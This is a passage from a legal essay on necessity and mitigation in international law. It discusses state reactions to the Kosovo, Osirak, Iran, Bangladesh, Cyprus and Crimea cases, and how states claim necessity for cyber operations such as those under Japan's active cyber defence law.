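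The appeal judges also found that Erdemović had not properly understood his plea, and sent the case back. He then pleaded guilty to a war crime instead of a crime against humanity, and in March 1998 a new panel sentenced him to five years. The panel accepted duress as a mitigating factor, but it also gave weight to his remorse and his help to the prosecutors, so duress explains only part of the reduction.

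States did not follow the majority when they wrote the statute of the International Criminal Court later in 1998. Under Article 31, duress can be a full defence even to killing if the accused acts necessarily and reasonably and does not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid. Criminal law therefore has no settled preference for mitigation over acquittal, but judges have an acknowledged power to impose a lighter sentence.

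Their method is hard to transfer to claims between states. When a court shortens a prison sentence, the victims lose no money, though they may feel it is unjust. But when a tribunal reduces compensation, the injured party has to bear part of the loss. If a tribunal halved the 2 million euros for the pumping station because the engineers had saved a city, its owner would have to cover the other million himself, even if he had done nothing wrong.

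## Unlawful force that states and UN bodies have tolerated

Most uses of armed force never reach a court that could reduce the remedy. Instead, other governments decide the consequences through votes, sanctions, payments and decisions about whether to recognise the outcome. They can be lenient without giving reasons, so it is often hard to tell whether they forgave an act because it prevented something worse or simply lacked the votes to respond.

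### Kosovo

In 1998 Kosovo was a province of Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. Most people in Kosovo were Albanian, and Yugoslav forces fighting Albanian rebels were driving civilians from their homes. The Security Council passed three resolutions on Kosovo that year and warned in two of them of an "impending humanitarian catastrophe", but none authorised force, and Russia opposed any that would. On 24 March 1999, after peace talks in France failed, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. The campaign lasted 78 days and, by Human Rights Watch's count, killed about 500 civilians.

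The Council met on the first evening of the bombing, which Russia called a violation of the Charter, according to the United Nations' *NATO Action Against Serbian Military Targets Prompts Divergent Views* (1999). The Dutch representative said his government would have preferred a Council resolution, but that one or two members had made this impossible and the available legal basis was "more than adequate". Other speakers had more reservations. Malaysia said it disapproved of force in principle and that states should seek the Council's approval if force became necessary, but added that the world could not stand idly by.

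Two days later Russia, Belarus and India proposed a resolution calling the bombing a "flagrant violation" of the Charter and demanding that it stop. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999) reports that twelve members voted against it and only Russia, China and Namibia voted for it.

This vote is the best-known evidence that the UN forgave the intervention, but it is weaker than it looks because five of the twelve states that opposed the draft (the United States, Britain, France, Canada and the Netherlands) belonged to NATO and were voting on their own conduct. Three of those five could also have vetoed the text. The other seven votes are more informative, because those governments could have abstained. But the draft combined a legal condemnation with a demand to stop bombing at once, so a government could have opposed it out of fear of what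 Yugoslav forces would do next. Slovenia objected mainly that the text ignored Yugoslavia's violations. It also argued that the Security Council has primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace, which is closer to calling the bombing lawful than to excusing it.

None of the NATO members that spoke admitted a breach. The United States called the action completely justified, and Britain called it "an exceptional measure to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe". Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor during the bombing, did not say publicly until 2014 that he had broken international law.

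Belgium came closest to asking for leniency. In April 1999, Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice. It accused Belgium of breaching the bans on force and intervention, among other obligations, in an application quoted in the Court's order of 2 June (International Court of Justice, 1999). Belgium's counsel, Rusen Ergec, replied in a speech on 10 May (transcript in International Court of Justice, 1999).

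He mainly argued that the bombing was a lawful humanitarian intervention. Article 2(4) prohibits force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, and he said NATO had never questioned either. He also relied on precedents, including India's intervention in East Pakistan, which he said the relevant UN bodies had not expressly condemned. Belgium was therefore using a tolerated intervention as evidence of a right to intervene, which Roberts warns about.

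Ergec raised necessity only in case the judges rejected his main argument. He defined it as a ground that "justifies the violation of a binding rule" to protect higher values from a grave and imminent peril. He said Belgium did not accept that it had broken any rule, and he named the ban on force only for the sake of argument. He cited the International Law Commission's draft, but his definition left out two of its conditions: that the act be the only way to avert the peril, and that the obligation not be peremptory. He argued instead that the rights NATO was protecting, such as the right to life, were themselves peremptory.

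The Court never ruled on this. In June 1999 it refused to order a halt to the bombing because it lacked prima facie jurisdiction, though it said that the use of force in Yugoslavia raised very serious issues of international law. In December 2004 it dismissed the eight remaining cases, holding that Yugoslavia was not a UN member when it sued and so had no access to the Court.

The war ended with Resolution 1244, which the Council adopted on 10 June 1999 by fourteen votes to none, with China abstaining. It placed Kosovo under UN administration and authorised an international force there, while reaffirming Yugoslavia's sovereignty. It did not address whether the bombing had been lawful. According to the meeting record (UN Security Council, 1999), the resolution's sponsors included Canada, France, Germany and Italy, which had all taken part in the campaign.

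The NATO states faced few consequences for the bombing. They paid Yugoslavia no reparation, and in 2000 the prosecutor of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided not to open an investigation into it. The only foreign government to receive compensation was China, which was not a party to the conflict and had a veto in the Security Council. An American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake on 7 May 1999, killing three people. The United States apologised and paid 4.5 million dollars to the victims and their families and 28 million dollars for the building.

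In 2000 an independent commission called the Kosovo bombing campaign "illegal but legitimate", a verdict people still quote. The Swedish prime minister had initiated the commission, and the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham led it. It judged the campaign illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. This is a clear example of mitigation, but the commission was a group of private experts and could not bind any state. Governments were more divided. In April 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention", saying it had no basis in the UN Charter.

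### Iraq's reactor and the unpaid redress

The Security Council did condemn a strike meant to prevent harm. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel told the Council that Iraq meant to build nuclear weapons there and that it had acted in self-defence. It said it struck before the reactor began operating because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had not reported any diversion of nuclear material.

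The UN Security Council condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter in *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour. The Council also affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection, and considered Iraq "entitled to appropriate redress for the destruction it has suffered" (UN Security Council, 1981).

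The resolution imposed no sanctions and set no sum, deadline or procedure for the redress. In November 1981 the General Assembly demanded that Israel pay prompt and adequate compensation, but the Assembly cannot compel payment. Israel agreed to compensate the French engineer's family. There is no public record that it paid Iraq, and Iraqi politicians were still raising the claim almost thirty years later.

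Formally, then, Iraq received everything the law of state responsibility provides. The Council identified the breach and upheld Iraq's full right to reparation, but did not enforce it. The Council can enforce reparation when its members want to. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council created a commission that awarded claimants $52.4 billion, which Iraq paid from its oil revenue over three decades.

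The leniency towards Israel owed much to American protection. The United States would not accept sanctions, so its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, negotiated a text without them. As its own penalty, the United States withheld deliveries of fighter aircraft for about two months. Kirkpatrick also gave one legal reason relevant to mitigation, saying that her government considered the strike unlawful solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On that view, a similar strike could be lawful if diplomacy had clearly failed, which is much more permissive than the resolution's wording suggests.

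Opinions of the strike later changed. After the 1991 war against Iraq, the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, thanked the former commander of the Israeli air force for making that war easier. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued, using Iraqi sources, that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined and secret weapons programme. If she is right, the strike increased the danger it was supposed to remove. Any rule that gives credit for preventing harm will face this difficulty, because tribunals judging the strike in 1982 and in 2002 could have reached opposite conclusions about the harm it prevented.

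Israel avoided even condemnation when it destroyed a suspected reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007. It did not acknowledge the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Hardly any government protested. Since Israel made no legal claim that other states could accept or reject, their silence is very weak evidence about the law.

### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, military bases, commanders and scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed nuclear facilities at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. The Fordow facility is inside a mountain, and Israel could not destroy it by itself. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout, and then at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

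Israel described its attack as pre-emptive, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. The United States told the Security Council in a letter of 27 June that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and stop it from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon. The evidence was mixed. The day before the attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. But in March the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

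Other governments disagreed about the law, and many avoided it:

- The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself without saying whether it covered this attack.
- Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he saw no reason to criticise either Israel or the United States.
- The BRICS group, which includes Russia, China, India and Brazil, condemned the strikes as a violation of international law and the UN Charter, but named neither country.
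- France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said that one might consider it legitimate to neutralise Iran's nuclear facilities, but that the American strikes had no legal basis.

Macron's answer is the closest recent equivalent to the Kosovo commission's verdict, and it came from the president of a permanent member of the Security Council. He did not say what consequences should follow, and France did not propose any.

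The Security Council held emergency meetings but adopted no resolution on the strikes. A condemnation like the one in 1981 was hardly possible, because this time the United States had taken part and could veto it. Iran demanded compensation and received none. In September 2025, the UN sanctions on Iran that had been lifted under the 2015 nuclear agreement came back into force after Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran had broken the agreement. That procedure concerned Iran's own conduct, but it meant that the state that had been attacked faced UN penalties within months of the strikes, while the states that carried them out faced none.

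On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump said the aim was to eliminate imminent threats from the Iranian government. Spain said the attack violated international law and refused to let American aircraft use its bases for it. Iran retaliated against Israel and against Gulf states, several of which host American forces. In March the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours, with Russia and China abstaining, but did not condemn the US-Israeli campaign.

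The second campaign makes it harder to treat the first as a rare emergency that other states could safely overlook. The mild reaction in 2025 gave both governments little reason to expect serious legal consequences. This does not prove that the reaction encouraged the war in 2026, since both governments had other reasons to attack.

### How early a state may defend itself

The legality of both the Osirak strike and the strikes on Iran depends on how early a state may act in self-defence, which is disputed. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this means a state must wait for the attack. *Anticipatory self-defence* is force against an attack that has not begun but is imminent. Some lawyers reserve *preventive* for force against a danger that might lead to an attack later, though usage varies.

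The classic test for self-defence comes from the diplomatic letters about the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Kress notes that the Nuremberg tribunal endorsed this test in 1946. The UN Charter was in force by then, and lawyers have disagreed ever since about whether it preserved the older right of self-defence.

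Supporters of anticipatory self-defence used to argue that Article 51 did not affect earlier custom. They now more often read "armed attack" to include an attack that is about to happen, but Kress finds no clear support for this in the wording. Vidmar also rejects the argument from custom, because states that signed a narrower rule in 1945 would have replaced any wider one. The best argument for the right is practical. If a missile is on its launcher and its crew has orders to fire, making the victim wait protects only the attacker.

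The harder cases concern dangers that are further off. In 2002 the United States claimed that it could use force against terrorists and hostile governments seeking weapons of mass destruction, even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Most states rejected this claim. In 2005 Kofi Annan proposed a compromise that would allow force against an imminent attack but no earlier, and many governments objected to that too. In 2016 and 2017, senior lawyers for the American, British and Australian governments argued that imminence no longer depends only on how soon an attack will come. Kress thinks their main concern was that some modern attackers and weapons are so hard to locate that a state may have to act earlier. Brazil and France have opposed this looser standard. Even the British attorney general said that states may not use force to stop a threat "from materialising in the first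 place".

A state that bombs a nuclear site usually argues that it is using its last chance. Israel reasoned that an attack on it might be years away, but that within weeks it would no longer be able to destroy the Osirak reactor without contaminating a city. This is a serious argument, because waiting can remove the safer options. But the acting state also has to show that the other government will build the weapon and then use it, which means predicting decisions that government may not have made.

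Kress gives the war of June 1967 as an example of how such predictions can go wrong. Israel attacked Egypt partly because many signs pointed to a coming Arab attack. Historians still dispute whether Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had decided to attack, and Kress thinks Israel may have fought the war on a mistaken assumption.

The acting states can also argue that the bombing of Iran in June 2025 was not anticipatory, because Israel and Iran were already in a continuing armed conflict. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, and it armed groups that were fighting Israel. But it is not obvious that either side may resume a conflict at will after an eight-month pause, and under the prevailing view that Kress describes, the right of self-defence ends once the defending state has halted and repelled the attack.

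If anticipatory force were only an excusable breach, as Vidmar proposes, tolerating it would not widen Article 51. This approach would be more honest, but few states have taken it up. Kress finds no notable tendency for states today to plead necessity for a use of force, and the American letter on Iran relied on self-defence. Pleading necessity instead of self-defence would also do little to help a state that strikes preventively. Necessity under Article 25 requires an imminent peril, which a state that can't show an imminent attack under Article 51 will usually struggle to show, and Article 26 may rule out the plea entirely for unlawful force.

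### Bangladesh, Northern Cyprus and Crimea

When unlawful force has created a new state or border, other states have had to decide more openly whether to accept the result.

In March 1971 the Pakistani army began a campaign of mass killing in East Pakistan, where people had voted overwhelmingly for a party that wanted autonomy. About ten million refugees fled to India, which armed and trained Bengali fighters. Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, and India then invaded in force. Its ambassador told the Security Council that India wanted to rescue the people of East Bengal, but India also relied on self-defence. The Pakistani air raids gave it at least an arguable case, so Vidmar goes too far in writing that nobody contests that the intervention was illegal.

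The Soviet Union vetoed Security Council draft resolutions calling for a ceasefire, so the matter went to the General Assembly, which voted 104 to 11 on 7 December to call for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of troops. India fought on until the Pakistani forces in the east surrendered on 16 December. The United States suspended some economic aid to India, but the UN imposed no sanctions.

According to Vidmar, 28 states recognised Bangladesh within weeks of its independence. In 1972, China vetoed Bangladesh's application to join the UN. Pakistan recognised Bangladesh in February 1974, and it became a UN member that September.

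Turkey's intervention in Cyprus ended differently. Turkey invaded in July 1974, after Greek officers and their Cypriot allies had overthrown the island's president, and said it was protecting the Turkish Cypriots under a 1960 treaty. Its troops occupied the north, which declared independence in 1983. In Resolution 541, the Security Council called the declaration legally invalid and asked all states not to recognise a new state there. Only Turkey recognises the north as a state. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Turkey to pay Cyprus 90 million euros for violating the rights of missing people's relatives and of Greek Cypriots living in the north. The court could make this order because both states had accepted its jurisdiction, but Turkey has not paid.

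In early 2014 Russian troops took control of Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula, and Russia annexed it after a hurried referendum. Russia said it was protecting Russians there. Vidmar argues that any violence against them was far too slight to justify self-defence, which would not give Russia a right to annex territory anyway. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on the referendum. The General Assembly then voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to ask states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. Western governments imposed sanctions, and very few states have accepted the annexation.

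### Did other states excuse these breaches?

Article 41 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires states not to recognise or support the results of a serious breach of a peremptory norm. If the ban on force is such a norm, this duty should have applied in the cases of Bangladesh and Kosovo as well as Northern Cyprus and Crimea. Vidmar argues that other states were released from the duty over Bangladesh and Kosovo because they accepted a humanitarian excuse, and that there was no persuasive excuse for Northern Cyprus or Crimea.

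Vidmar argues that NATO's unlawful force separated Kosovo from Serbian rule. Article 41 would have barred states from helping to keep Kosovo separate, yet Resolution 1244 required them to do so. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and 108 states had recognised it by the time Vidmar wrote. In its 2010 advisory opinion on the declaration, the International Court of Justice explained that some earlier declarations had been illegal because of their connection with unlawful force or similarly grave violations, but it did not include Kosovo's among them. Vidmar concludes that, because of the UN bodies' actions, the bombing no longer gave rise to a duty of non-recognition, although it remained illegal.

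He also has to explain how anyone can waive the consequences of breaking a peremptory norm. He argues that the ban on force is peremptory but the duty in Article 41 is not, so states can weigh that duty against humanitarian concerns. He relies on the Court's 2012 judgment in a dispute between Germany and Italy. The Court held that Germany kept its immunity from lawsuits in Italian courts even for grave war crimes, because immunity is a procedural rule that does not conflict with the ban on those crimes. The judgment supports his general point that the consequences of breaking a peremptory norm are not all peremptory. But the Court did not decide whether states may set Article 41 aside, and accepting the result of a forbidden war seems more closely tied to the ban itself than a rule about which court may hear a case is.

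The comparison with Northern Cyprus is his best evidence. Turkey has controlled Northern Cyprus for more than fifty years, yet other states still don't recognise it, so military control alone doesn't explain why they recognised Bangladesh. Bangladesh also won wide recognition within months, too soon for governments to have grown tired of withholding it. An obvious possible explanation is that India had ended the killing there.

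But other explanations are possible. The people of East Pakistan were a majority of Pakistan's population, had won a national election and had declared independence months before India invaded. Many governments could have recognised their right to self-determination without judging India's conduct. India also withdrew its troops by March 1972, whereas Turkish troops are still in Cyprus and Russia claims Crimea as its own. Pakistan eventually recognised the new state, whereas neither Cyprus nor Ukraine has accepted its loss of territory. James Crawford, quoted by Vidmar, says the Pakistani withdrawal produced a fait accompli that other states "had no alternative but to accept".

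Kosovo raises similar doubts. By 2008 the UN had administered the territory for almost nine years under a binding resolution, so governments could reasonably attribute its separation from Serbia to the Security Council rather than NATO. The Court did not rule on the legality of the bombing in its advisory opinion, so it did not have to consider whether to excuse it. Vidmar notes that states opposing independence objected mainly that Serbia had not consented, which suggests that they did not think Article 41 barred recognition. They may have accepted an excuse for the bombing, but they may equally have believed that the Article 41 duty never applied, either because the bombing was not a serious breach of a peremptory norm or because it did not create the new state.

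An excuse would be easier to establish if governments had said that the force was unlawful and that they accepted its results because of the harm it prevented, but hardly any did. The UN scholar Ian Johnstone suggests that the General Assembly's silence on Kosovo may show acquiescence. Vidmar replies that China and Russia fiercely condemned the bombing and that acceptance was far from uniform. India called it senseless violence, and Cuba spoke of international delinquency. Vidmar therefore relies on recognition and binding resolutions instead of silence, but those acts are nearly as ambiguous when no reasons are given for them.

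A veto can also prevent the Security Council from condemning an act that most states reject. The Council condemned neither the bombing of Yugoslavia nor the seizure of Crimea, and in both cases a permanent member was responsible. Counting Council condemnations therefore would not distinguish NATO's act from Russia's. General Assembly votes are better evidence because no state can veto them, but they may not show whether states will accept the outcome. The Assembly called on India to withdraw, yet most of its members recognised Bangladesh soon afterwards.

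Vidmar's reading is plausible for Bangladesh and possible for Kosovo, but the record doesn't prove it in either case. Even if he is right, the leniency he describes goes to third states, which may deal with the new government, and to the people who live under it. India and the NATO members gained only indirectly, and they escaped the consequences of using force because nobody could impose them.

Article 41 is also of little use for strikes like those on Iraq and Iran, because destroying a reactor or a data centre creates no new state or border that other governments could refuse to recognise. The consequences that matter after such a strike are condemnation, sanctions and compensation. In 1981 the Council condemned the strike on Iraq but imposed no sanctions, and it left Iraq to collect compensation by itself.

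## Disabling a dangerous computer system abroad: what states now claim

States rarely plead necessity for armed force, but several governments now say they could plead it for a cyber operation. Suppose a criminal gang attacks hospitals through a server it rents in another country. The quickest way to stop the attack may be to break into the server remotely and delete the gang's program. Nobody crosses the border, and governments disagree about whether such an operation breaks any rule of international law. If it doesn't, the state that carries it out needs neither a defence nor lenient treatment.

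### Is remote access a breach?

The African Union takes the strictest view. It declared in its 2024 common position that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, however little harm the access causes. France's armed forces ministry wrote in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state may breach French sovereignty.

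Many Western governments judge whether a remote operation breaches sovereignty by its effects, as did the international experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial but influential restatement of the law on cyber operations. On this view, an operation breaches sovereignty if it injures people, damages equipment or permanently stops it working. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021), co-written by the manual's general editor, Michael Schmitt, describes it as unsettled whether lesser effects also breach sovereignty.

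An operation can also breach sovereignty by interfering with or usurping another state's governmental functions, such as holding elections or collecting taxes. The Tallinn experts gave the example of police who, without another state's consent, take over servers on its territory that control a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. Law enforcement belongs to the territorial state, so this is a breach even if the police damage nothing.

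The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. Jeremy Wright, then its attorney general, said in 2018 that he could not derive such a rule from the general principle of sovereignty, beyond the existing ban on coercive intervention in a state's affairs. As of 2021, Arimatsu and Schmitt knew of no other state that shared this view.

The United States has avoided committing itself. Schmitt and Vihul (2017) noted that the Defense Department's position on sovereignty appeared to have changed. In 2020 the department's general counsel, Paul Ney, said there was too little consistent state practice to show that custom generally forbids remote operations on another state's territory without its consent. A year later the US government told a UN expert group that such an operation could be unlawful in certain circumstances, even if it was neither a use of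 force nor an intervention.

These differences decide whether a state needs a defence. If the police delete the gang's program and change the server's password, the African Union's view is that they committed a breach when they logged in. Under the effects-based view, the deletion may be too slight to be a breach, but exercising police power abroad may be one anyway. In Britain's view, the operation probably breaks no rule, because it coerces no government.

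Governments also act in ways that are hard to reconcile with the strictest statements. In 2019 the French gendarmerie took over a server near Paris that controlled malware called Retadup, and used it to remove the malware from about 850,000 infected computers, many of them abroad. The operation drew little public objection, but it helped the computers' owners, so the lack of protest is weak evidence that other states would tolerate an operation that shut down something they wanted to keep running.

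### Acting before anyone knows who is responsible

*The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann 2023) uses an invented case to show why the plea of necessity appeals to governments. The pressure in Norway's main pipeline from the Troll gas field begins to fluctuate severely, and technicians expect the pipe to burst within hours. Specialists find malware in the control system and trace it to a server in a town near Moscow. They could destroy the server with their own malware, but they don't know who owns it.

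Norway could take countermeasures only if it could show that the attack was attributable to Russia, or that Russia had failed in its duty of due diligence. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a private group can commit one without a state's involvement. Necessity requires neither attribution nor an earlier breach. Norway has said that a state pleading necessity does not have to attribute the cyber operation to any particular state.

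Investigators have become better at tracing attacks, as Lahmann acknowledges, but they still need time. Even if they identify the hackers, they must show that a government instructed, directed or controlled them. Spáčil's *Plea of Necessity* likewise presents the plea as a way for states to protect themselves against operations they cannot attribute.

Arimatsu and Schmitt add cases in which countermeasures pose a problem even when the attacker is known. One state might repeatedly interrupt another's electricity for short periods without damaging anything. A victim unsure whether this violates its sovereignty would hesitate to take countermeasures, but it could still plead necessity if the interruptions were grave enough. Necessity can also cover an attack that is about to begin, when it is too early for countermeasures.

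The other conditions could still defeat Norway's plea. If workers could close the valves by hand and supply homes from elsewhere, destroying the server would not be the only way to prevent the harm. If the operator had ignored a known flaw in its control system, Norway might have contributed to the emergency. Lahmann thinks emerging norms on basic cyber security could make a finding of contribution more likely.

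The server near Moscow might also run software for a local hospital, so destroying it could seriously impair an essential interest of Russia. Arimatsu and Schmitt would resolve any doubt about this against the acting state. An operator with a few hours to save a pipeline may not be able to find out what else the server runs.

### What governments have published

CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* collects statements by eight governments from 2019 to 2024. All eight accept that necessity can apply to cyber operations, but they differ in how much they say about its conditions.

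Germany, in one of the most detailed statements, would identify an *essential interest* by either the infrastructure under attack or the kind of harm. Some critical infrastructure may qualify, and protecting citizens from serious physical harm always does. The Netherlands names the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential interests. Arimatsu and Schmitt warn that a government cannot make something an essential interest just by labelling it "critical". Their example is a port, which may be essential to a country that imports its food and medicine by sea but not to one that imports them overland.

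Germany and the Czech Republic both accept that a *grave peril* need not involve physical damage. Germany counts large-scale functional failures, and says that the more important an interest is to the basic functioning of a state, the less grave the peril has to be. Both would let a state act before it has assessed the full potential damage, but the Czech Republic, following the International Law Commission's wording, requires that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establish the peril.

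The Czech statement also restates Article 25's conditions on alternatives and on other states' essential interests. Germany quotes the "only way" requirement and adds that a state may act before it knows where an attack came from, but should keep trying to find out so that it can substantiate its reasons.

Norway is the most explicit about innocent states. It says that if an attacker uses infrastructure in a third country, the victim state may under certain conditions disrupt the operation there, even if this violates the third country's sovereignty. Norway requires that the obligation set aside be "of lesser weight or urgency" than the interest in danger. Sweden mentions strict conditions and adds that necessity will rarely be available. Japan gives no cyber-specific conditions and says only that a state may invoke necessity when it meets the requirements of Article 25.

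States describe necessity in different words, and the choice affects whether the operation remains a breach. Norway writes that a state may act "in breach of an international obligation" and still not incur responsibility, and Sweden says necessity may "excuse" non-performance. The Netherlands calls it a ground of justification, and Germany says it may preclude wrongfulness. Norway and Sweden therefore come closer to treating necessity as a complete form of mitigation, but Norway also speaks of precluding wrongfulness, so it would be risky to build a theory on these phrases.

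None of the eight passages mentions compensation, so a hosting company could not tell from them whether a foreign government that destroyed its server would pay for it. Their cyber examples concern hostile operations or the effects of those operations, and would have to be read much more broadly to cover a computer on which a developer is still training a dangerous AI model.

### Japan's power to neutralise foreign servers

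Besides publishing a position, Japan enacted legislation in May 2025 on what its government calls "active cyber defence". The law allows the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to break into computers that attackers are using and stop the attacks. In March 2026 the cabinet decided that operations would begin on 1 October (Jiji Press, *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct*, 2026).

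Jiji Press' *Japan Launches Active Cyberdefense Program* reports that operations began on 1 October and describes both police and military powers as active. But @IT's *政府が「攻撃元サーバ」に踏み込む 10月始動「能動的サイバー防御」で何が変わる？* (2026) says that only the military's neutralisation powers took effect that day, and that the police provisions were to follow by November. The rules on using communications data to detect attacks start in autumn 2027, according to Jiji Press' *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始*, so for the first year Japan can neutralise servers but lacks part of the system meant to help it find them.

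Báo Mới's *Nhật Bản sẵn sàng vô hiệu hóa nguồn phát động tấn công* explains that officers may enter a computer through a security flaw, then remove malware, change passwords or switch the machine off. They normally inform the computer's administrator afterwards. The law does not envisage destroying servers, according to @IT. The permitted methods are fairly mild and mostly reversible, which would help Japan argue that it had not seriously impaired another state's interests.

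Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025) sets out the approval steps in the bill:

- Specially designated police officers may act if they detect a suspected attack and must act immediately to prevent serious harm.
- They need prior approval from an independent oversight commission, though in an emergency they may notify it afterwards.
- If the computer is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister.
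- For a sophisticated foreign attack on government systems or critical infrastructure, the prime minister may order the military to respond together with the police. This also requires outside approval, with the same exception for emergencies.

In December 2025 Japan's government added guidelines under which the National Security Council deliberates on the response and the National Cybersecurity Office coordinates the agencies, according to Mynavi News' *能動的サイバー防御とは？* (2026). Private companies do not get the right to hack back.

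These steps resemble some of the conditions for necessity. The police must find a danger of serious harm and an urgent need to act, and consulting the foreign minister lets the government consider another state's sovereignty. The commission that approves operations can stop a reckless one, but because it is a Japanese body applying Japanese law, its approval can't make an operation lawful towards the country where the server is.

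The Japanese government told the Diet that some measures would not violate another state's sovereignty, and that it could justify others under international law as countermeasures or on grounds of necessity. Like Belgium in 1999, it treats necessity as a fallback argument without conceding a breach.

Japan's earlier statements make it harder to maintain that police operations involve no breach of international law. CCDCOE's *National position of Japan (2021)* quotes the government as accepting that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty without being an unlawful intervention. The government relied partly on the Permanent Court's Lotus judgment of 1927, which bars a state from exercising its power in another state's territory. An officer who enters a foreign server under Japanese police law is arguably exercising Japan's power in that way.

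The 2021 position also offers a slower route. Japan holds that states owe due diligence in cyberspace, so it could warn the country hosting the attackers and take countermeasures if that country breached its duty by failing to act. This would respect the other government more, but it could alert attackers who have contacts in that government.

China objected strongly to Japan's policy in December 2025, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it a major shift from defence to offence (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks*, 2025). He asked whether Japan meant to use self-defence as a pretext for pre-emptive "cyber aggression", and promised a firm response to anything that harmed China's sovereignty. He did not discuss necessity. Japan may regard deleting a program as a limited emergency measure, but China has already said that it sees the policy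 as preparation for attack.

The first public test of the law came within weeks. On 24 October 2026, the hosting company GMO Internet asked the government to use its new powers, according to Jiji Press' *GMO Asks Govt to Take Active Cyber Defense Measures*. Intruders had broken into servers it rented out for automated currency trading, and 26,739 servers may have been affected. Some customers reported trades they had not made, and the apparent attacker demanded money.

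GMO is not among the infrastructure companies that the law mainly protects, but it argued that the government should consider the threat to people's savings. Two days after the request, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said the government would choose among all available responses, "including access and neutralization measures" (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Says Active Cyber Defense Will Be Used Strategically*).

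It is unclear what the government then did. *Japan's GMO Internet Confirms Attacker Site Taken Down* (2026) reported that an attacker's site was offline by 28 October, and *Japan Govt Seeks Website Block after GMO Cyberattack* (2026) reported that a day later the government was seeking to have a website blocked. Neither event shows that officers broke into a server, because a hosting company can take a site down itself. Mynavi News' *企業への不正アクセスが急増 サイバー被害、歯止め利かず* (2026) reported that the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, would not say whether the government had used its powers, because answering could reveal its response to the attackers. The government does not appear to have confirmed any neutralisation operation by early November 2026.

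Kihara's reason is sensible operationally, but secrecy is a poor basis for a legal precedent. Other governments can't accept or reject a plea of necessity if they don't know Japan made one.

Another case that autumn involved no reported break-in. On 4 November the police announced that they had worked with Google to disable servers behind a botnet of more than 1.3 million household devices, according to Jiji Press' *家庭用ＩｏＴ機器に不正ソフト*. The police supplied the information and Google deleted the servers. If a company can lawfully do this in time, a state cannot invoke necessity to justify breaking into the servers, because that is not the only way to stop the attack. The government still expects to need its own powers, and on 6 November it announced an emergency package that includes improving its ability to access hackers' servers, according to Associated Press' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity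 package following a wave of attacks* (2026).

### Does the plea invite mistakes?

Arimatsu and Schmitt think necessity is often a more defensible basis for responding to a serious cyber operation than self-defence or countermeasures, but they do not want its use to become routine. In their view, a state must act as a reasonable state would in the same circumstances, and if several methods are about equally likely to work, it must choose the least harmful. It can't plead necessity if the territorial government is willing and able to stop the attack. Most of the Tallinn experts also thought that a state must accept lawful help from a third country, such as decrypting systems locked by malware.

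Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, worries much more about abuse. Necessity lets a state violate the rights of countries that had nothing to do with the attack. Cyber incidents also develop quickly and are hard to trace, so a government may misread one and act against the wrong target. The country that owns the target may then treat the response as a new attack. Schaller warns that frequent use of the plea could cause escalation and, in the longer term, threaten international peace.

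He also objects to how the *Tallinn Manual* words the rule. The manual replaces Article 25's negative wording with a rule under which states "may act" when three conditions are present. The ban on seriously impairing other states' essential interests and the bar on states that contributed to the danger appear only in its commentary. Schaller accepts that the two versions are substantially the same, but a government looking for permission to act will find it more easily in the manual.

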